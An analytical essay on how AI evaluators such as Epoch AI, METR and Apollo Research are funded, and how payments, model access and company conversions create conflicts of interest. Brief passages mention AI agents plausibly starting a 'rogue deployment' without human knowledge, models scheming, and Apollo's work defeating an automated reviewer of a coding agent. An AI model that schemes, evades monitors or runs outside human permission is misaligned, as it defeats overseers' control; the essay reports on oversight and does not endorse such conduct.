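In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had found fatal errors in about a third of the original benchmark's problems. A corrected version came out a month later. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. OpenAI paid Epoch for a "FrontierMath Data Audit" in 2026, so it may have financed some of this work. A client that uses a test has good reason to want it fixed. But all scores from before the correction, including o3's 25%, came from the flawed set.

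### How much Epoch earns from clients

Epoch raised $10.3 million from donors and clients in 2025 and spent $5 million, according to Epoch AI (2026). Epoch does not say how much came from clients. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more, and subtracting these from the total gives a rough figure for client income.

| Source, 2025 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $8.57M | 83% |
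| Jaan Tallinn | $0.60M | 6% |
| Four other donors with published amounts | $0.79M | 8% |
| Everything else, including all clients | about $0.35M | 3% |

The figure in the last row is probably too low. Epoch had 13 commissioned projects that year, which would average at most $27,000 each, though it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants. This may be partly because $1.2 million of the donations are dated January 2025, and Epoch may have counted them toward 2024.

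Adding the two years together avoids this problem. Epoch raised about $17.7 million in 2024 and 2025, and the listed donations account for $14.2 million. The other $3.5 million came from clients, small donors and Schmidt Sciences, whose grant has no published amount. If Epoch counts grants in the year it lists them, clients supplied at most about 20% of its income.

That share has probably fallen since. Coefficient gave Epoch $26.1 million in 2026, over five times what Epoch spent in 2025. Epoch could survive losing OpenAI as a client much more easily than losing Coefficient's funding.

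Client fees also do little to help Epoch qualify as a public charity. Epoch left its fiscal sponsor in early 2025 for its own new corporation, whose first tax return appears in Siviq's *Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc*. The corporation received $100,000 in fees in 2024, apparently from one customer. Only $5,000 of that counted as public support under the test for charities that sell goods or services.

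### Why Epoch still takes commissions

Epoch still works for AI developers. It argues that clients help pay for its public research and show it which questions matter to people making important decisions. It prefers projects it can publish and insists on editorial independence in whatever it publishes.

Some of this work has been useful to the public. Google DeepMind paid for a joint paper on combining scores from different benchmarks, and Epoch used the paper's method to build its Capabilities Index, a single measure for comparing models. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, said the company was applying the method to its unreleased models. A group working only from public data would find it hard to have that kind of influence.

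Developers can also afford large projects, and it seems fair that they should pay to have their own products examined. If a donor spends $500,000 to test a rich company's model, that money can't go to another project. If a nonprofit turns down paid work from a developer, the company's own staff or a less careful contractor may do it instead.

These arguments are weaker for work that Epoch cannot publish. In 2025 it was considering testing models before their release, but worried that confidentiality agreements would prevent it from sharing what it learned. Among other evaluators, METR refuses payment from developers, while Apollo Research charges them.

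### Influence without orders

A client can influence a nonprofit without asking it to change a result, most easily by choosing the question. DeepMind commissioned an Epoch report on whether AI could keep growing at its recent pace until 2030, and Epoch concluded that the obstacles were probably surmountable. That conclusion may well be right, but a developer is more likely to commission that report than one on how its safety tests fall short. If enough of a nonprofit's work comes from developers, everything it publishes could be accurate and still leave out subjects its clients would rather not discuss.

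Donors choose research questions too. Coefficient gave Epoch $2.7 million for a public tracker of data centers, and it uses Epoch's research in its own planning. Unlike an AI developer, though, Coefficient doesn't sell the models that Epoch evaluates.

Clients may also see results early, which gives them time to prepare a response or improve a product before their competitors see the results. A contract may let clients delay publication, or may restrict what the nonprofit says about the arrangement. Epoch was always free to publish FrontierMath scores, but it was not free to name its sponsor.

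The hope of more work is harder to deal with in a contract. OpenAI has paid Epoch for the original benchmark, Tier 4, the data audit and the new verifiers. Staff who want another contract have a reason to be tactful, even if OpenAI never mentions one. They might describe a bad result more gently or postpone an awkward test.

Bad results may also go unpublished. If a company commissions five private evaluations and agrees to publish only the best two, both reports can be accurate and still mislead readers. A public list of every evaluation, made before anyone knows the results, would help. Epoch's list of clients partly serves this purpose, but it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000.

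### Factory audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when auditors depend on the companies they audit comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants in the control group chose and paid their own auditors, as usual. For the other plants, Duflo and colleagues changed three things at once: they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool, and sent people to repeat a random selection of the auditors' measurements.

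Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Under the new system, they reported more truthfully and falsely passed a much smaller proportion of plants. Harvard Business School, in a summary for managers, puts the reduction in falsely favorable reports at 80%. The plants with the reformed audits also cut their pollution, so the false reports had been doing harm.

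The experiment shows that client payment can corrupt an audit market, even when the auditors measure something as concrete as smoke. It can't show how much of the improvement came from the pool, because the pool was introduced alongside random assignment and repeat measurements. The repeat measurements alone could have made auditors more honest, regardless of who paid them, because they expected someone to check their readings.

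Someone else can check a benchmark score, like an emissions reading, by repeating the test, as Epoch did with o3. This is harder when only the developer can run the model, and harder still when the question is whether a model is safe enough to release, because two honest evaluators may disagree about that.

The markets also differ. Gujarat had many plants and a standard audit, so it was practical to assign auditors at random. AI has a handful of leading developers and few evaluators with the skill to test their models. A small market could make the conflict of interest worse, because each client matters more to an evaluator. But AI evaluators mostly work in public view and may have more to lose from a scandal. The Gujarat results are a good reason to distrust evaluations that the developer pays for, but we can't use them to estimate how many of those evaluations are wrong.

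### What would help

Disclosure takes little effort and would have prevented much of the anger over FrontierMath, because contributors could have decided whether to take part. But readers who know about a conflict still can't tell how much to discount the result. Epoch could help them by publishing what each client pays, as it does for most of its large donors.

A contractual right to publish protects an evaluator against a company delaying or suppressing its results. The right should also let the evaluator publish how the work was funded and the terms of access. But the company can still choose not to hire the same evaluator again after a critical report.

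A central pool could prevent developers from punishing an evaluator by taking their business elsewhere. For example, six developers could each pay $2 million a year into a fund, and an independent body could use the $12 million to assign evaluators at random. The developers would have to give confidential access to evaluators they had not chosen, which they might refuse to do unless the law required it. They could also stop contributing if the pool were voluntary.

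Britain's Alignment Project already pools money from several AI companies and uses independent review, but it funds research rather than audits of its backers. A pool would also replace an evaluator's several clients with a single payer, making the evaluator more independent of each developer but very dependent on whoever runs the pool.

A nonprofit can cap any one client's share of its income on its own, as some grantees already do with donors. But a large donation raises the limit without making the staff who work for OpenAI any less dependent on OpenAI's money. If Epoch had a 10% cap, the October 2026 grant from Coefficient would by itself allow another $2.5 million from one client, enough to pay for a whole benchmarking team. A separate cap for each team would be more meaningful, but difficult for a small organization to keep.

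### Who pays under Illinois law

An Illinois law will require large AI developers to have independent audits from 2028. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, developers must themselves hire auditors each year to check whether they comply with the law's rules on safety frameworks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says a developer may pay its auditor but may not make payment depend on the results. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other.

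In practice, the developer will choose and pay the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat's control group did. The ban on conditional payment rules out the crudest kind of pressure, but a developer can still decline to rehire an auditor it found too strict. The state may also struggle to check the auditors' work, because the law gives no state body an explicit right to see unredacted reports (DLA Piper, 2026), although developers must keep them for as long as they deploy the model and for five years afterwards. Federal legislators are also discussing independent audits, so Illinois's rules on who pays may not be final.

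The law could still create a large new source of earned income for nonprofits that test AI models, since auditors must have demonstrated competence in the safety of such models and few organizations have it. Some would have to change their finances first. Epoch, for example, invests part of its reserves in semiconductor and AI stocks, and would probably have to sell any shares it held in a developer before auditing that developer.

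## METR: refusing money from AI developers

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) refuses money from AI developers, whereas Epoch sells them work and tries to limit their influence through its contracts. The Berkeley nonprofit studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves). It tests new models, reviews companies' risk reports and investigates incidents in which agents did something nobody intended.

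Outsiders can repeat some of METR's tests on public models, but not its work that uses companies' internal information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers. Readers got METR's main conclusions about risk but had to take much of the reasoning on trust, which would be harder if Anthropic had paid for the report.

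### The rule and its earlier version

METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations "made by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. The phrase "at the direction of" seems to cover grants that an employee recommends from a donor-advised fund.

METR used to be more open to donations from AI developers' employees. In an undated appeal on the EA Forum, it was open to such donations as long as none came from senior decision-makers and the total stayed below half of its funding. METR had not taken payment from developers for evaluations then either, so the change was in its policy on employees' personal donations.

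METR probably changed its policy in 2025 or 2026, though its donation pages don't date or explain the ban. The old appeal mentioned "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies, which suggests it was written in 2025, and the ban appears on a page that METR updated after May 2026.

Two developments could explain the change. First, employees' shares had become so valuable that gifts from employees might have reached the old limit. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) ties the next wave of money to AI companies' stock market listings. Second, developers want evaluators whose independence they can defend in public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that got nearly half its income from Anthropic's employees would struggle to meet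 that standard.

People can reasonably disagree about whether gifts from AI developers' employees are a problem. An employee who donates to METR probably wants a strict evaluator. But employees usually own shares in the company, and a damaging report could lower the value of those shares. A reader of a favorable report can't tell which motive mattered more to the donors, or whether METR's staff worried about the conflict.

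The ban also leaves gaps. As worded, it stops current employees of developers such as Anthropic from giving METR even $100, but it doesn't cover investors or former employees who still own shares. Jaan Tallinn, whose money SFF distributes, led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, a co-founder of Schmidt Sciences, took part. METR has accepted money from both SFF and Schmidt Sciences.

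*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes a similar complaint about AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations that METR staff helped write. The standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. METR names many of its donors, but readers have to find out for themselves what stakes each one holds.

The rule must also be hard to enforce, because METR recommends giving through Every.org, which passes on donations in batches. METR repeats the rule on its Every.org page, but it probably has to rely on small donors to follow it.

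### Who pays instead

METR's first big institutional support came through the Audacious Project. TED, the nonprofit known for its talks, runs the project, which brings wealthy donors together to support a few large proposals each year. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration with the research institute RAND. About $17 million of this was for METR to develop ways of testing whether AI systems can act autonomously and to help companies and governments run the tests. RAND concentrates on whether people could misuse AI systems.

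The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024) set a 2027 target for making rigorous safety tests available for any new AI system before its release. Spread over three years, METR's $17 million would come to about $5.7 million a year, more than two thirds of what METR spent in 2024.

The Audacious Project's donors include the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation. METR didn't say in its announcement which of them paid for Canary, but most are better known for work on health and poverty. The grant therefore probably brought new money into AI safety, which a grant from Longview would have been less likely to do.

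METR's other named donors fall into several groups:

- **Foundations.** They include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the Sijbrandij Foundation.
- **Pooled funds and advisers.** METR has received money from Longview's and Effektiv Spenden's funds and from Astralis, as well as grants that SFF recommended.
- **Individuals.** METR thanks people from the trading firm Jane Street, Dylan Field, who co-founded the design company Figma, and several others.
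- **Governments.** Britain's AI Security Institute has given money. METR also earns a small part of its income from the European AI Office, which it helps to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

METR's list gives no amounts, and it doesn't say what most of the donors paid for. Donations through Every.org are unrestricted.

Coefficient is not on the list, which is unusual for an AI safety group of this size. It could be among the "many others" METR thanks without naming. Some of Dustin Moskovitz's money could also reach METR through SFF.

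METR had revenue of $13.6 million and spent $8.2 million in 2024, according to its tax return in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. Contributions made up 99.7% of the revenue and investment income the rest, with no income reported from services. METR ended the year with $5.4 million in net assets, exactly the year's surplus, because this was its first year of accounts as a separate corporation. It had begun as a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), another Berkeley nonprofit.

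The tax records show little about who decided to fund METR. Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC* lists three organizations that gave it grants in 2024: ARC, Founders Pledge and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The largest grant was a little over $4.5 million, a third of METR's revenue. If ARC made it, much of the money may have been donations that ARC had already raised for the team. The other two organizations mostly pass on money from their own donors. The three grants totaled less than $5 million, so most of METR's income that year came from sources not named in these records.

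METR has since raised far more. Its *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November, sought around $5 million for each of METR's three main areas of work in 2026. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. This is nearly five times the roughly $15 million it had sought, and more than eight years of spending at the 2024 rate. METR is now larger, and donors may pay over several years, but refusing money from AI developers has clearly not left it short of funds.

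### Free tokens

METR's conflict-of-interest policy mainly commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports on companies. It refuses money from AI developers to reduce conflicts. It does accept free tokens from them, the units in which AI companies measure and charge for the use of their models, and discloses this.

METR calls the free tokens "significant" and uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. It is hard to object to a company providing free tokens for tests of its own model, since a company that wants an outside evaluation should bear that cost. Tokens that METR uses for other research or for writing its software are closer to a cash donation, because METR would otherwise have to buy them.

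METR discloses that it receives tokens, but its funding page doesn't give their value. They may not appear on its tax return, because American charities leave donated services out of the contributions they report there. A yearly estimate of the value of each company's tokens would help readers judge how much METR depends on that company. It would also help METR's donors see how much replacing the tokens would cost if the company stopped providing them.

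### Developers can say no

Access to unreleased models is much harder to replace than funding. METR has many donors and can ask another foundation if one stops giving. But only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its first industry-wide risk assessment, in early 2026, and if OpenAI withdraws, nobody else can give METR access to OpenAI's internal models.

The terms of this access used to be very restrictive. METR's staff tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what they found. METR later explained that these were informal pilots, not audits. Some later arrangements let companies review and approve METR's reports.

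METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was written under better terms. The four companies could not veto the report and saw a draft only a week before publication. But they could redact their own non-public information, and METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to the conclusions. A company could also leave without a public announcement until it had approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left.

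METR admitted that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected the design of the process and smaller decisions. It objected to relatively few redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. One reader replied that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation.

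This is good evidence that an evaluator can feel pressure from a company that doesn't pay it, because METR had little reason to exaggerate the problem. Still, the report concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. The companies are unlikely to have chosen that as the headline finding themselves.

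By the time of the October assessment of Anthropic, METR had won the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether METR's findings depended on that information. Anthropic still decided what to remove, but METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can see from the table how much is missing, which they could not have learned from the early pilots.

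METR is also working more closely with Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (October 2026) reported that the six METR employees had equipment from the company and space in Anthropic's offices. They can learn far more there than from documents Anthropic has chosen. But they also depend on Anthropic for equipment, workspace and access, which is in some tension with its requirement that evaluators be operationally independent.

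### Secrets and jobs

Developers need to trust METR with their secrets, so METR restricts what its own staff can see and say. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers testing an unreleased model can see its output, and they refer to the model by a code name such as "playful-panda", even among themselves.

METR staff may use only public information when commenting on a developer, and should avoid sweeping statements about what AI companies can do except in official communications. If a METR researcher learns something alarming inside a company, the public will normally hear about it only through a report that the company can redact.

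These precautions are reasonable. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. A serious leak could make companies withdraw access, and METR could not replace that access by raising more money.

Job moves from AI companies to METR create another kind of dependence. METR needs people who understand how leading companies train their models, and many such people have worked at those companies. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Tom Cunningham, who joined in 2025, both came from OpenAI. Barnes later sold all of their OpenAI shares to avoid a real or apparent conflict with METR's work. On leaving OpenAI, Barnes had also signed an agreement not to disparage the company, but now understands from lawyers that it is probably unenforceable.

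Jobs that staff may want in the future are harder to deal with. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator whose sister works at the company he is assessing. During the assessment, she offers him a job there at four times his salary, and he worries that he would lose the offer if he wrote a critical report. Bak-Coleman says AEF-1's employment check would miss this offer, as well as recent employment and past consulting.

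METR's commitment to disclose conflicts could cover a job offer from an AI company if METR knew about it, but an evaluator who is only hoping for an offer may never say so. A rule against joining a company within a year of assessing it would reduce the temptation, but might also put off the people METR most wants to hire.

### What the rule costs

Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, gives some idea of how much money METR is turning down. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* lets it take money from developers and their employees, even for evaluations, as long as the funder gets no editorial control. Transluce publishes the share of its revenue that comes from them each year. In 2025, Anthropic employees supplied 32% and OpenAI employees 6%, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves and had not yet done a paid evaluation.

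If employees had supplied the same 38% of METR's total, on top of its $71 million from others, they would have given about $44 million. METR's old limit would have let them give nearly $71 million, almost as much as everyone else combined. Both figures are probably too high, since some of METR's current donors may give because it refuses this money. Even if METR lost $44 million, AI safety as a whole lost less, because employees who can't give to METR can support other groups.

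Transluce's policy gives readers precise information. Someone reading its evaluation of an Anthropic model knows that nearly a third of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic's employees, but will find it harder to know how much less to trust the evaluation. METR's readers don't have to make that adjustment for donations. Transluce's approach suits work that others can repeat, because they can check the result. METR's stricter rule is more valuable when the evidence is secret and readers have to rely on the evaluator's judgment.

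Refusing money from AI developers also leaves METR with less to compete with the salaries they pay. The technical staff listed on its 2024 tax return earned between about $145,000 and $244,000 from METR, and some received additional pay from a related organization. METR now lists about two dozen technical staff. Giving each of them another $250,000 a year would cost about $6 million, roughly three quarters of its total spending in 2024.

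Any nonprofit that hires AI researchers has this problem, but the rule prevents METR from using AI companies' fees or their employees' gifts to solve it. Recent donations have evidently helped, since METR's *Progress Report* (2026) partly credits donors for a series of new hires, including researchers and an experienced chief operating officer.

Dealing with many donors also takes time. METR names 17 donors or groups of donors and publishes regular progress reports for them, but doesn't say how many hours this takes. If each of the 17 needed two weeks of staff time a year, that would be 34 weeks, or about $130,000 for someone earning $200,000 a year. This is small compared with the $44 million that employees might have given. One application can also reach many donors at once, as with the Audacious Project.

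The rule could become more expensive if laws require outside evaluations. If METR audited developers under the Illinois law and kept its rule, its donors would pay for audits that developers are supposed to fund. METR could leave the audits to other evaluators, since it has said it would be happy for them to do this kind of work. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay. Evaluators that charge developers would find it harder to get that pay if METR offered the same service for free.

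## Apollo Research becomes a company

Apollo Research, a London group that charges AI developers for evaluations, moved further from the nonprofit model than Epoch or METR. It tests AI models for scheming, which means pursuing their own goals while appearing to do what people want. Apollo was a nonprofit project until January 2026, when it became a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside shareholders' interests. Unlike a charity, a PBC can sell shares.

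### From sponsored project to company

Apollo Research launched in May 2023 with eight staff and Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, as its fiscal sponsor. It was $1.4 million short for its first year and thought it could use another $7 million to $10 million. In its launch post, Apollo said it might become a public benefit corporation, depending on how much philanthropic money it could get and whether it found a product that both sold and increased safety. It would have preferred donors or governments to pay for everything, because maximizing profits from auditing would create "obvious perverse incentives".

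Donors paid for much of Apollo's early work. Open Philanthropy funded Apollo in June 2023 and later added $2,178,700 for general support. Apollo had planned to leave its sponsor within a year, but more than two and a half years later it still had a sponsor.

By then Apollo expected AI safety to become a large market. In its January announcement, Apollo Research (2026) said that demand for its evaluations was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. Apollo had raised a seed round, a startup's first large sale of shares, from the venture fund Fifty Years and nine other named investors. Investors had offered more than Apollo wanted to take. Apollo did not publish the amount.

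The investors' money was for a new product team, which Apollo keeps separate from its research. The team builds Watcher, a tool that monitors coding agents (AI systems that write and run software). The research side still evaluates models and advises governments, and donors pay for part of this work.

Apollo has since opened an office in San Francisco. In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* said Watcher was monitoring trillions of tokens a month for customers including multinational companies. That is a lot of use for a young product, but it doesn't show how much customers pay.

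### Paying the charity a fair price

If the founders of an American 501(c)(3) charity want to move its software into a company they own, the company must pay fair market value, because the charity's assets must keep serving charitable purposes. If insiders underpay, they can owe a tax of 25% of the shortfall, and another 200% if they don't correct it. The charity could also lose its tax exemption, and a state attorney general could sue to recover the assets.

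The IRS will presume that a public charity's price is fair if the charity takes three steps:

1. Board members with no conflict of interest approve the sale in advance.
2. They rely on suitable evidence, such as an outside valuation.
3. They record their reasons at the time.

Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted, then bought it from the nonprofit at that value. In its announcement, Apollo does not give the price or say who approved the sale on the nonprofit's behalf.

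The rules are stricter for a private foundation, which generally cannot sell anything to its insiders or to a company they largely own, even at a fair price. A charity that expects to become a company therefore has another reason to keep passing the public support test.

Even an accurate valuation may come to much less than donors spent. If they gave a project $10 million and its code and name are worth $1 million, the company owes the charity $1 million. The staff's skills may be worth far more, but the charity doesn't own them, and employees can normally leave to start a company without paying for what they learned. The company also doesn't have to pay for the published research, because anyone can already use it.

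The donors get nothing from the sale. A grant cannot turn into shares, because a charity has no owners and a donor cannot take back part of a gift's value. A foundation that wants shares in the new company must invest new money. One way is a program-related investment, which *A grant isn't always the right tool* (Anderson and Brown, 2026) describes as a loan, share purchase or other repayable funding for a charitable purpose. Only a small fraction of foundations make such investments.

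Apollo had not decided what would happen to the nonprofit. It said the remaining money would serve the nonprofit's mission, for example by supporting other work on evaluations, scheming and AI governance. The nonprofit could legally pay the company to do charitable research, as long as the nonprofit supervised the spending. But this would return the sale money to the buyer, so people with no stake in the company should decide whether to do it.

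### What a PBC must do

Delaware law, under which many startups incorporate, requires a PBC's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public purpose in its charter. A director who turns down a profitable but harmful contract is therefore on firmer legal ground than one at an ordinary company. But the law rarely forces directors to refuse such a contract, because a court will usually accept any informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest.

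Only shareholders, not past donors, can sue to enforce the balance, and at an unlisted company those suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares. Holders of a majority of the shares can approve removing the public purpose from the charter, unless the charter requires a larger vote.

Apollo therefore added its own protection by reserving the third and sixth board seats for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The board had three seats in January, so the mission director had one vote in three. If the board grows, that share will fall to one in five before the sixth seat adds a second mission director. Apollo has not announced a veto for these directors, so the others could outvote them. They can still see what the company is planning, object, and resign publicly if they lose an important vote.

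The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing valuable shares by refusing to promise not to criticize the company, so he seems unlikely to stay quiet to protect a contract. But his successor might be more accommodating, and the announcement does not explain who appoints or removes mission directors. Apollo said it was still working on other safeguards.

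### Two other conversions

Ought, a research nonprofit, made a similar change in 2023. It had built Elicit, an AI tool that finds scientific papers and extracts information from them. Ought sold the intellectual property to a new PBC, also called Elicit, and most of its staff moved there (Ought, 2023). Three directors with no conflict of interest approved the sale, with advice from nonprofit lawyers and an independent valuation. This closely matches the first two steps in the IRS procedure.

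Elicit raised $9 million in a seed round led by Fifty Years, the fund that later backed Apollo. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was one of Elicit's angel investors. Elicit sells a research tool, so his investment isn't awkward in the way it would be for a company that evaluated Google's models.

Ought kept a stake in Elicit. Taking shares instead of cash lets a charity benefit if the company succeeds, but it is riskier. Suppose a buyer offers a charity either $2 million in cash for its software or 10% of a company worth $20 million. If later investors reduce the charity's stake to 5% and the company then sells for $200 million, the shares bring in $10 million, but they bring in nothing if the company fails.

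Shares also don't pay salaries until they return money. Ought expected to do very little for the next few years, and said it might resume its activities if Elicit did well and returned profits to its investors. Startups usually reinvest their profits, so it may be a long time before Ought receives any.

Luthien, which develops tools for controlling coding agents, became a for-profit company in early 2026. Luthien said grant cycles were slower than the market it wanted to influence, and it was still waiting for the IRS to let it receive tax-deductible donations. It had also joined Seldon Lab, a startup accelerator that required a for-profit structure.

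The accelerator's rule is the strongest of these reasons. Luthien could have solved the tax problem by finding a fiscal sponsor, and some funders decide quickly. BlueDot decides on its Rapid Grants in five days on average, according to Manifund, but these grants are capped at $20,000. A group that needs several hundred thousand dollars often has to wait longer.

Luthien did not have to buy intellectual property from its nonprofit, because the founders had assigned their work directly to the company when they incorporated it. This is enough as long as the nonprofit owned nothing useful, such as code that its grants had paid for. Luthien dealt with existing grants donor by donor, which makes sense because a restricted grant doesn't automatically transfer to a company when the staff move there.

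Luthien's founders hold shares that carry seven votes each. If everyone else's shares carry one vote, the founders can outvote all the other shareholders while owning just over an eighth of the company. This arrangement protects the mission from investors but not from the founders, who have only signed pledges to uphold it. Luthien's charter also allows an outside body to elect a mission director, but the company has postponed the appointment and set no deadline.

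| | Ought and Elicit | Apollo | Luthien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's payment for intellectual property | A stake in Elicit | The assessed value | None |
| Safeguards in force | Independent board and outside valuation for the sale | Outside valuation for the sale, and one mission director | Founders' pledges and extra votes |
| Still undecided or not in force | Whether Ought resumes its activities | The second mission director, other governance rules and the nonprofit's future | The mission director |

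Ought's sale had the best-documented process of the three, and only Apollo has an outside mission director. None of them has announced a rule that would let someone outside the company block a decision that harms the mission.

### Did Apollo need investors?

Apollo's claim that a nonprofit could not reach the necessary scale looks weaker than it did in January 2026. METR has since raised about $71 million in commitments while refusing money from AI developers, and Coefficient has recommended more than $70 million for Redwood. A nonprofit that does evaluations can clearly become large, but Apollo could not have counted on such funding when it converted, and donors might have been less generous to a group that charges developers.

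The argument is stronger for Watcher. Companies that use coding agents can pay for their own monitoring, so donors have little reason to subsidize them. Apollo still had to pay engineers before it had many customers. A nonprofit can sell software, but it has to fund development with donations, savings or loans.

Apollo could have kept a nonprofit in control of a company that took outside investment, as OpenAI does. This would have given the mission stronger legal protection but might have put investors off. Nonprofit control is also less secure than it looks. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 but had to take him back within days.

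In 2023 Apollo paid less than competitors and wanted to raise salaries as it grew. As a company, it can also offer staff shares, which helps it compete with AI developers for hires without paying everything in cash up front. The shares are valuable only if Apollo's value grows, so staff who hold them have a personal interest in its sales.

A company can raise money whenever it finds a willing investor, while some grantmakers accept applications only once or twice a year. But becoming a company makes donations slower and harder to get. Donors can't deduct gifts directly to the company, and a private foundation that funds it has to follow the same expenditure responsibility procedure as when it funds another foundation. British subsidy rules may also limit the company's government grants. If Apollo wants philanthropy to keep paying for some of its research, it has a practical reason to keep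 the nonprofit open.

The conversion probably made Apollo less dependent on any one donor. It can now draw on AI developers, Watcher's customers, investors and philanthropists, though these sources are not equally reliable. Investors' money lets Apollo operate for longer, but once that money is spent, Apollo needs either enough sales to cover its costs or another funding round. Part of the new money also came from a familiar source, Macroscopic, which is among the largest AI safety grantmakers.

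### Evaluating your own customers

Apollo Research published its conflict-of-interest rules eight weeks before it announced the conversion. Under these rules, it generally asks companies to pay a fair market price for the evaluations they commission, and it refuses any payment that depends on the result. It also turns down grants and investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company cannot work on evaluations of that company.

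These rules prevent some serious conflicts of interest. OpenAI cannot buy a tenth of Apollo while Apollo is testing OpenAI's models, or pay Apollo a bonus for a clean report. The ban on investment should also help if Apollo wants to do audits under the Illinois law, which has a similar rule.

The rules don't remove Apollo's incentive to win more business, which is the main worry when auditors depend on clients, as in Gujarat. Becoming a company strengthens that incentive. If employees own shares in Apollo, a large new contract with OpenAI could make all of them richer. Apollo can recuse an employee who owns OpenAI shares, but recusal wouldn't work here because it would have to cover everyone who owns Apollo shares.

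The rules, as published, also don't cover investors who have stakes in AI developers. Macroscopic, an Apollo shareholder then called the Center for Emerging Risk Research, took part in Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021. If it still holds that stake, it could lose money when Apollo publishes a damaging report on Anthropic. Apollo could list such holdings in its evaluation reports, which would cost less than turning the investors away.

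Apollo's closest public relationship is with OpenAI. It tested OpenAI's o1 model before release in 2024, and the two worked together in 2025 on training models not to scheme. Apollo also ran evaluations for all the other major developers that year, according to its *About Apollo*, so OpenAI isn't its only possible customer. But Apollo's home page carries praise from OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its co-founders. That praise may help Apollo sell to other companies, which would give it another reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

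In November 2026 Apollo described a pilot that would place six evaluators at OpenAI for four months. A notice beside Apollo Research's *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024) says the pilot covers training, evaluations and the use of models inside the company, and that public reports will explain the limits on what the evaluators could do. These reports should be a better test of Apollo's independence than its general rules, especially if they disclose who paid and whether OpenAI could remove any findings.

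So far Apollo has not obviously softened its public criticism. Apollo Research's *Our blog* lists Senate testimony in which its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, warned that tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse. In a September post, Apollo argued that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught recent incidents, including one involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These statements are consistent with Apollo's 2023 promise to speak out if its own tools proved inadequate.

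They also suit Apollo's business. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as a developer's employees, and it is one of the few organizations that could supply such evaluators. This doesn't make the proposal wrong, and METR, which doesn't charge developers, also works inside Anthropic. But a legislator who hears the argument from Apollo should know that Apollo would probably earn money from the change.

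Watcher, Apollo's own product, creates a different conflict of interest. In October 2026 Apollo published lessons from trying to defeat an automatic reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The reviewer and Watcher seem to do related jobs, so OpenAI may be both Apollo's customer and its competitor. If so, Apollo has a reason to be gentle with OpenAI and a reason to make OpenAI's safeguards look worse than Watcher, and having both incentives doesn't make its judgment neutral.

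### Will the product crowd out research?

Apollo has only a few leading AI developers to evaluate, but thousands of companies use coding agents. If six developers each paid Apollo $1 million a year for evaluations, it would earn $6 million, compared with $50 million if 1,000 companies each paid $50,000 for Watcher. Investors who want a large return will mostly want Apollo to grow Watcher, even if they care about safety.

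Becoming a company may help Apollo's research that supports its product. Apollo hopes to use more computing power to improve its monitoring, and what it learns from customers' agents could help it study dangerous behavior. Research on why training makes models scheme is harder to sell, as is policy work that leads to a rule its customers dislike.

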